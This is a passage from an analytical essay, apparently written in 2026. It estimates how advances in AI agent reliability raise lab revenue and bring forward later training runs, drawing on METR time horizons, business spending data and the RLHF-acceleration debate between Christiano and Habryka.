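where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. Extending its curve to 99 per cent success gives a task of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

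This formula also shows why capability and reliability are hard to separate. If GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon doubled and the curve kept its shape, its success rate on 25-minute tasks would rise from 80 to 88 per cent. The same improvement would make the model more reliable for customers with short tasks and let customers with long tasks use it for harder work.

The 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons have grown at the same rate. In METR's original data, the first doubled every 212 days and the second every 213, as the philosopher Toby Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long as the 50 per cent one, so at that rate models would take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80 per cent of the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports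 that task lengths now double roughly every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the 80 per cent horizon has kept pace, the 14-month delay is now about seven months.

On this measure, reliability has grown as fast as capability, but from a lower starting point. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and reached a less encouraging result. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

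Accuracy rose substantially over those two years. The overall reliability score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on the assistant tasks they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

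Over roughly the same period, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fiftyfold while this kind of reliability lagged. But most customers don't pay for consistency as the study measures it. The study scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always fails scores 1, and a model that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, so a model could become far more useful while its consistency score fell. The study shows that models didn't become much more predictable, but it doesn't show how many tasks passed their delegation thresholds.

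### Do errors compound as the formula predicts?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs, and average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones. Length made very little difference to tasks that extracted structured data, perhaps because they repeat the same simple operation.

Agents can also become less accurate over the course of a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long task to 44 per cent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. When this happens, the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks, because it assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed.

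Average success rates mix tasks that a model nearly always completes with tasks that it nearly always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

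Another analysis that Zhao cites found that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for a model to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row than for an even chance of succeeding once. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and luck decided each run, they would have to be about five times shorter (taking the 80 per cent horizon as a quarter of the 50 per cent one). So a model is more consistent on any particular task than its average success rate suggests, and a customer who learns which tasks it can do may get dependable work from a model that fails half of METR's tests.

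The same pattern limits the gains from retries. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results are mixed, and the customer can always identify a correct answer. Three attempts at every task would raise the share of tasks completed from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. If every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the share would rise to 87.5 per cent.

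### Why did coding agents sell so well?

Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, after it released Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures suggest the models were doing harder work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest 50 per cent time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to about five hours for Opus 4.5 and then about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

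The length of tasks that agents can complete reliably seems to have grown less over those months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, which is only slightly longer than GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025. However, half an hour is a rounded figure and probably doesn't reflect Opus 4.6. The difference over a few months may also be noise, since METR's two horizons have grown in parallel over the long run.

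Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes spending data on more than 85,000 American businesses, although its customers are more likely than average to be start-ups or technology companies. The share of these businesses buying from Anthropic was already rising before Opus 4.5. It rose by 2.1 percentage points in October 2025, to 14.3 per cent, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). By April 2026 it had reached 34.4 per cent.

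Most of the money comes from very few customers. SaaStr reports that 1 per cent of the businesses on Ramp account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar pattern among individual users. Employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who didn't use the programming tool Claude Code, and about 20 times as much for each of the top 5 per cent of those who did.

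So the surge came largely from heavy users of coding agents. In programming, a test suite can run thousands of checks in minutes, and a developer can reject a bad change before it reaches customers, so an agent doesn't need to be highly reliable before developers delegate work to it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability.

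Most AI use still seems to happen with a person nearby. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), a study by Ramp's researchers, found that businesses' use of AI models is steady through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend, and that the weekend share isn't rising. This is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's view that most of the labs' revenue comes from a few hundred companies with agents running around the clock. It doesn't show that people check every step, though, since a programmer can start an agent on a Monday morning and leave it unsupervised until after lunch.

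Businesses also buy models that they wouldn't trust to replace an employee. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

The coding surge most likely happened because models could do larger pieces of work in a field where mistakes were already easy to catch. Greater reliability probably helped too, since a developer who finds fewer errors can review more code in a day, but the spending data can't show how much it helped.

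### Did poor quality slow Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's slower third quarter of 2026 might be a case of declining reliability reducing revenue. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to a period when the company's models did worse in practical quality compared with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But these complaints don't establish that the models had become less reliable, since people can also dislike a model for its manner, speed or usage limits.

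The heaviest spenders cut back in August, but customers didn't leave in large numbers. The top 1 per cent of firms spent $9,873 per employee in July, 13 per cent less in August, and $9,568 in September. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose by another 0.25 percentage points in September, to 43.8 per cent, while OpenAI's rose by 1.12 points to 40.6 per cent.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, mainly blames falling prices. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the effective price of a million tokens at $0.68 in September, down 41 per cent from its March peak of $1.15. A firm that spent the same amount in both months would have bought about 1.7 times as many tokens in September, which would be surprising if customers had lost faith in the models. In October, AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65 per cent to a new peak, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian,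 2026).

The part of the slowdown that poor quality could explain depends on how much growth one expected. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, which is $1.4 billion less. Price cuts and discounts account for $0.6 billion of that shortfall. If summer holidays reduced use as much as the December holidays do, about 20 per cent for two weeks, they would account for another $0.5 billion. That leaves about $0.3 billion, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue, for poor quality, limited capacity and everything else. But if Anthropic would otherwise have kept growing at 144 per cent a quarter, the shortfall was $11 billion, and prices and holidays explain only a tenth of it. No company of that size could keep up such growth for long, so $1.4 billion is the more sensible shortfall to use.

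Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 still scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on software engineering, by 167 to 164. If customers preferred OpenAI's coding models that autumn, the reason was something those benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability in daily use or price.

Businesses kept signing up for Anthropic despite the outages and usage limits in the spring. In April, it overtook OpenAI in adoption among Ramp's businesses for the first time, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Outages differ from incorrect answers, but both interrupt customers' work.

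### Switching and renewals

Customers' behavior when a new model appears is better evidence of how reliability affects revenue than their stated opinions. In a study of more than 80,000 people cited by Rabanser and colleagues, unreliability was the most commonly mentioned concern about AI, but that finding doesn't show how many of them spent less because of it.

An October 2026 working paper by four economists used card payments to follow subscribers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that customers often cancelled or changed provider as new models appeared. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the biggest providers kept fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, and that only 2.9 per cent of Americans paid for AI at all.

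Businesses are a little less likely to cancel. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4 per cent of their business customers a month. At that rate, a lab would still have 61 per cent of them after a year. The similar rates suggest that businesses were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers. But by May, 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI provider, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Many of them may have kept their old provider too, since 52 per cent of the businesses that used either lab used both.

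A business that already pays both labs can move work from one to the other in an afternoon without cancelling anything, so cancellation rates miss most of the response to a better model. They also can't show much about how customers value reliability unless one lab is clearly more reliable than another. Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading providers' models were about equally reliable, so customers may care a great deal about reliability and still have no reason to switch.

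We also lack direct evidence of how much more customers would pay for a more reliable model. Getting it would require selling two versions of a model at different prices, where the versions differ only in how often they make mistakes.

### How large is the effect?

The main argument for a large effect is that more reliable models could do work that customers don't yet delegate. A customer-service agent that issues refunds at night has nobody to catch its mistakes, so it has to be much more reliable than a coding assistant. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Weekend use suggests that labs have sold very little unsupervised work so far, and a model reliable enough to do a common type of this work could raise revenue quickly.

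How much a customer gains also depends on how they use the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so this engineer eventually has little reason to pay for a better model. The other wants the agent to work for as long as possible before it fails. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish, so this engineer keeps gaining from each improvement.

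However, some of the work that models can't do needs more than consistency. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that produced equally poor designs more consistently would be no easier to sell.

Companies can also make a product more reliable without a better model, by having a second model review the first one's work, running automatic tests, or sending only doubtful cases to a person. These methods use more tokens, so a lab that charges by use may earn more from a model that needs them than from one that gets things right the first time. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) lists models that need fewer tokens for a given job as one of the forces pushing businesses' spending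 down.

No study has isolated reliability's share of revenue growth, so even a rough range for the period since late 2025 rests on guesses. Suppose better models caused half of the growth, and wider adoption and better products caused the rest. Reliability might then account for a fifth of the models' contribution if customers mainly paid for harder work, or four-fifths if they mainly paid for fewer mistakes on work they had already tried. That would be 10 to 40 per cent of total revenue growth. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because so much of the growth came from coding, where errors are easy to catch. If reliability meant only predictability, as in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the share would be close to zero, since predictability hardly improved.

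A lab could replace these guesses with a measurement. It could give randomly chosen customers a version of a model that makes fewer mistakes on the same tasks, keep the price and speed the same, and compare their spending with that of other customers over the next few months. No lab seems to have published such a test.

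## How much would one advance in reliability enlarge later training runs?

Without such a test, the effect of an advance has to be pieced together by following the money from customers to the training run. Suppose a lab finds a method that makes its models fail less often on tasks they can already do. Its effect on later training is roughly the product of five quantities:

$$x = \text{revenue gain} \times \text{share new to the industry} \times \text{compute response} \times \text{training response} \times \text{lead time}$$

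### Putting numbers on the steps

If a lab's sales triple in a year and reliability accounts for a fifth of that growth in logarithmic terms, reliability raised sales by about 25 per cent. But labs combine many methods to improve reliability. If ten methods contributed equally to the gain, each raised sales by about 2 per cent. If reliability accounted for a tenth of the growth and 50 methods contributed equally, each added 0.2 per cent. If it accounted for two-fifths and three methods contributed equally, each added 16 per cent.

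Some of that revenue is taken from rivals, who then have less to spend on training. Between a fifth and a third of Anthropic's growth in the first half of 2026 may have come at OpenAI's expense, so 70 per cent is a reasonable middle value for the share of revenue not taken from rivals. That share could be as low as 30 per cent when customers are mostly switching between labs, as they may have been in autumn 2026.

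Over the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's compute costs rose about 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in revenue. The figure would be 1 per cent for a lab that keeps compute in proportion to sales, and might be 0.1 per cent for one that already has more money than it can spend on chips.

Training compute grows as fast as total compute only if the lab keeps the same split of compute between research and serving customers. New customers need chips too, so the middle value is based on the assumption that 1 per cent more total compute means 0.7 per cent more training compute.

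The last step is to estimate how much sooner the method arrived because of this lab's researchers. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lab pays for its next run out of a year's revenue and a rival would have found the method after four months, only a third of that year's gain is due to the discovery.

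With the middle values, the next training run is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × ⅓ ≈ 0.16 per cent larger.

### Converting compute into time

A lab whose compute grows *G*-fold a year would have reached a given size anyway, only later. An increase of *x* brings that date forward by

$$\text{days} = 365 \times \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln G}$$

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 1 per cent increase equals about 2.6 days of growth, and a 10 per cent increase equals about 25 days. The middle estimate, a 0.16 per cent increase, equals about ten hours.

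The table changes one step at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Time gained, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the lab's revenue | 0.2% | 2% | 16% | 1 hour to 3.4 days |
| Share new to the industry | 30% | 70% | 90% | 4 to 13 hours |
| Rise in compute per 1% of revenue | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2 to 21 hours |
| Rise in training compute per 1% of compute | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% | 6 to 15 hours |
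| Lead over the next discoverer | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | 3 to 31 hours |

Using all five low values gives less than a minute, and using all five high values gives five weeks. Neither result is likely, because errors in separate guesses tend to offset one another. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly half an hour to five days.

The revenue step is the largest source of uncertainty. Its high value is 80 times its low value, compared with 12 times for the lead and ten times for the response of compute. A lab would therefore remove more of the uncertainty by running the customer experiment than by any amount of work on the financing.

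The loop multiplier hardly matters by comparison. With a loop gain between 0.2 and 0.5, it would multiply the effect of a lasting increase by 1.25 to 2, which is less than the spread in any row of the table. This increase doesn't last, because once others have the method, the ten hours shrink by at least half with each later run. The multiplier would change the answer only if the gain were close to or above one.

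Two other adjustments are about as large. Better algorithms also bring capabilities forward, so extra compute saves less time than the formula implies. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while compute quadruples, 1 per cent more compute brings overall progress forward by 1.5 days instead of 2.6. The ten-hour estimate is also for only one lab. Anthropic's sales are about two-fifths of the generative AI market, so the same dollars spread across the industry would save about four hours.

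For comparison, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It would take more than 30 typical reliability advances to cancel out that delay, even if their effects added up perfectly.

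### The dispute over human feedback

People in AI safety have argued about this kind of effect for years, mostly in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second rates highly. The method helped turn language models that only continued text into assistants that do what a user asks.

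Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first with Amodei as his manager. He intended it as a foundation for harder methods, such as having AI systems help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended the work against the criticism that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

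His first argument was that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it for commercial reasons. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small too.

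Christiano also doubted that holding the method back would have gained much, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then scaled up faster once they noticed. He thinks most useful safety work will happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, and he would rather the first transformative training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending.

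In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

The post appeared two months after ChatGPT, and Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. No other lab had built its own RLHF pipeline in the meantime except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

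Christiano gave more weight to other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and had made it much easier for people to try, which exposed a large gap between what the public thought language models could do and what the models could actually do. He thought that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the release of GPT-4 would have closed the gap anyway. He preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

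Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he guessed was $200–500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and thought the increase could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The conversion above gives 5 to 13 days if compute grew in proportion to investment. Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most AI investment, and because he feared a race among more companies.

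A rival may respond to a successful product by spending more on training. The five-step estimate omits this possibility because it treats a rival's lost customers as lost training. Google did not need ChatGPT's revenue to decide that it had to compete, and in such a case the share that is new to the industry could exceed 100 per cent.

### What later events settle

Habryka was right about the size of the market. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold, so the argument that making models usable mattered little for profits looks weak in hindsight. The $10 billion now looks small, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about that much on capital projects every five days in 2026. It may have mattered more when fewer people were investing.

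It is still unclear how much of the success was due to RLHF. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. Habryka treated it as a natural experiment, because Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF and he considered the result commercially unviable. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Microsoft may simply have done a poor job of the training it used instead of RLHF.

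OpenAI had also released two similar models, one trained with RLHF and the other trained to imitate highly rated answers. Christiano cited comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. A commenter objected that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of a product's value once thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. If the commenter was right, the commercial benefit of RLHF was largely reliability, which ordinary benchmarks would not have measured.

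*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's note, reports that OpenAI's first RLHF assistant matched GPT-3 with about a hundredth as many parameters, which makes it far cheaper to serve. This figure looks stronger, but the GPT-3 in that comparison had no assistant training, so the result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitation.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) provides better evidence on timing. It states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. So at least one other lab had an assistant months before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that OpenAI's release brought the market forward by months, not years. This evidence can't show when assistants would have appeared without the early research, because Anthropic's founders had been close to that research.

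One reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano disagreed, saying that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. But he conceded that the safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers would have lost less by waiting for RLHF than he had thought.

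The value of an extra day has also changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei and Christiano are right that safety work is most productive near the dangerous stage, speeding up AI by four days did little harm in 2018 but would do more now.

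### Does the revenue also pay for safety?

Anthropic has long argued that a safety-minded company has to compete. In a 2023 post, it said that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so researchers need access to frontier models, which are expensive. The company counted RLHF as safety research even though RLHF also made money. It hoped other developers would invest more in safety if they saw that safety work made models more valuable.

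In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked Anthropic to state openly whether it had released Claude to fund research. Another doubted that this was the reason, given how much funding the company could already get.

A larger budget can fund more safety research, but faster AI progress leaves less time to do it. Suppose a lasting rise in revenue gives a lab 1 per cent more compute and 1 per cent more safety research. If compute grows fourfold a year, the extra compute brings each advance forward by 2.6 days, and safety researchers everywhere lose that time. If the lab did all the world's safety research, the extra work would make up for the lost days after about nine months, since 1 per cent of that period is roughly 2.6 days. If it did a fifth of the research, this would take more than three and a half years, because researchers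 elsewhere would lose the same time without getting any of the extra money. These estimates assume that safety research grows in proportion to its budget, which is optimistic if good researchers are harder to find than money.

A company's influence on its competitors may matter more than the money. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy a successful company's safety practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He writes that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

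This kind of influence depends on a lab's position among its rivals, so revenue taken from them counts fully toward it, even though that revenue adds little to the industry's compute. An advance that mainly moves customers from a careless lab to a careful one could be good for safety and have almost no effect on the pace of AI. But the careful lab would have to keep the advance to itself. If it publishes the method, or rivals work it out, they gain the same customers' trust and the lab loses its lead. Safety researchers usually want other labs to adopt their methods, which often means giving up that lead.

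Commercial success can also change a company's priorities. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls a race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and observes that Anthropic was winning it while preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus barely mentions existential risk and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. In his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that.

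Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". It also delayed its next pretraining run a month after Mowshowitz concluded in October that it wouldn't slow down on its own. The delay had a real cost, but a modest one for a company that had just raised more than $100 billion.

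### When the effect is close to zero, and when it is large

In late 2026, the financial effect of a typical reliability advance is probably closer to two hours than ten. Anthropic holds close to $250 billion but lacks chips, buildings and power that it can use soon. Another billion dollars of revenue would mostly add to its cash or raise the rent on existing chips. This cash also weakens the case for selling more to fund safety, because a lab in this position can already afford any safety research it wants to do.

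The effect is also close to zero if the lab's product engineers were about to find the same method. Customers complain about common failures, and every lab has people working on them. A safety researcher who fixes one of these may be only a few weeks ahead of the product team. Work on rare or hidden failures is less likely to duplicate that team's work, but customers who never see those failures won't pay much to have them removed.

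The effect is large when a result opens a market early and money is scarce. For example, a small lab's advance might make an unsupervised customer-service agent dependable enough to sell a year before any competitor's. Assume the lab's revenue rises 50 per cent, nine-tenths of the increase is new to the industry, and compute rises in proportion. If training compute grows 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in total compute, the lab's next run is 36 per cent larger, which puts it 81 days ahead of schedule. If the lab has a tenth of the industry's compute, the industry gains about nine days.

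An advance in reliability could also enlarge training runs by showing investors that customers will pay for unsupervised agents. A lender who had doubted this might then finance several labs that want to build such agents, including some that had nothing to do with the advance.
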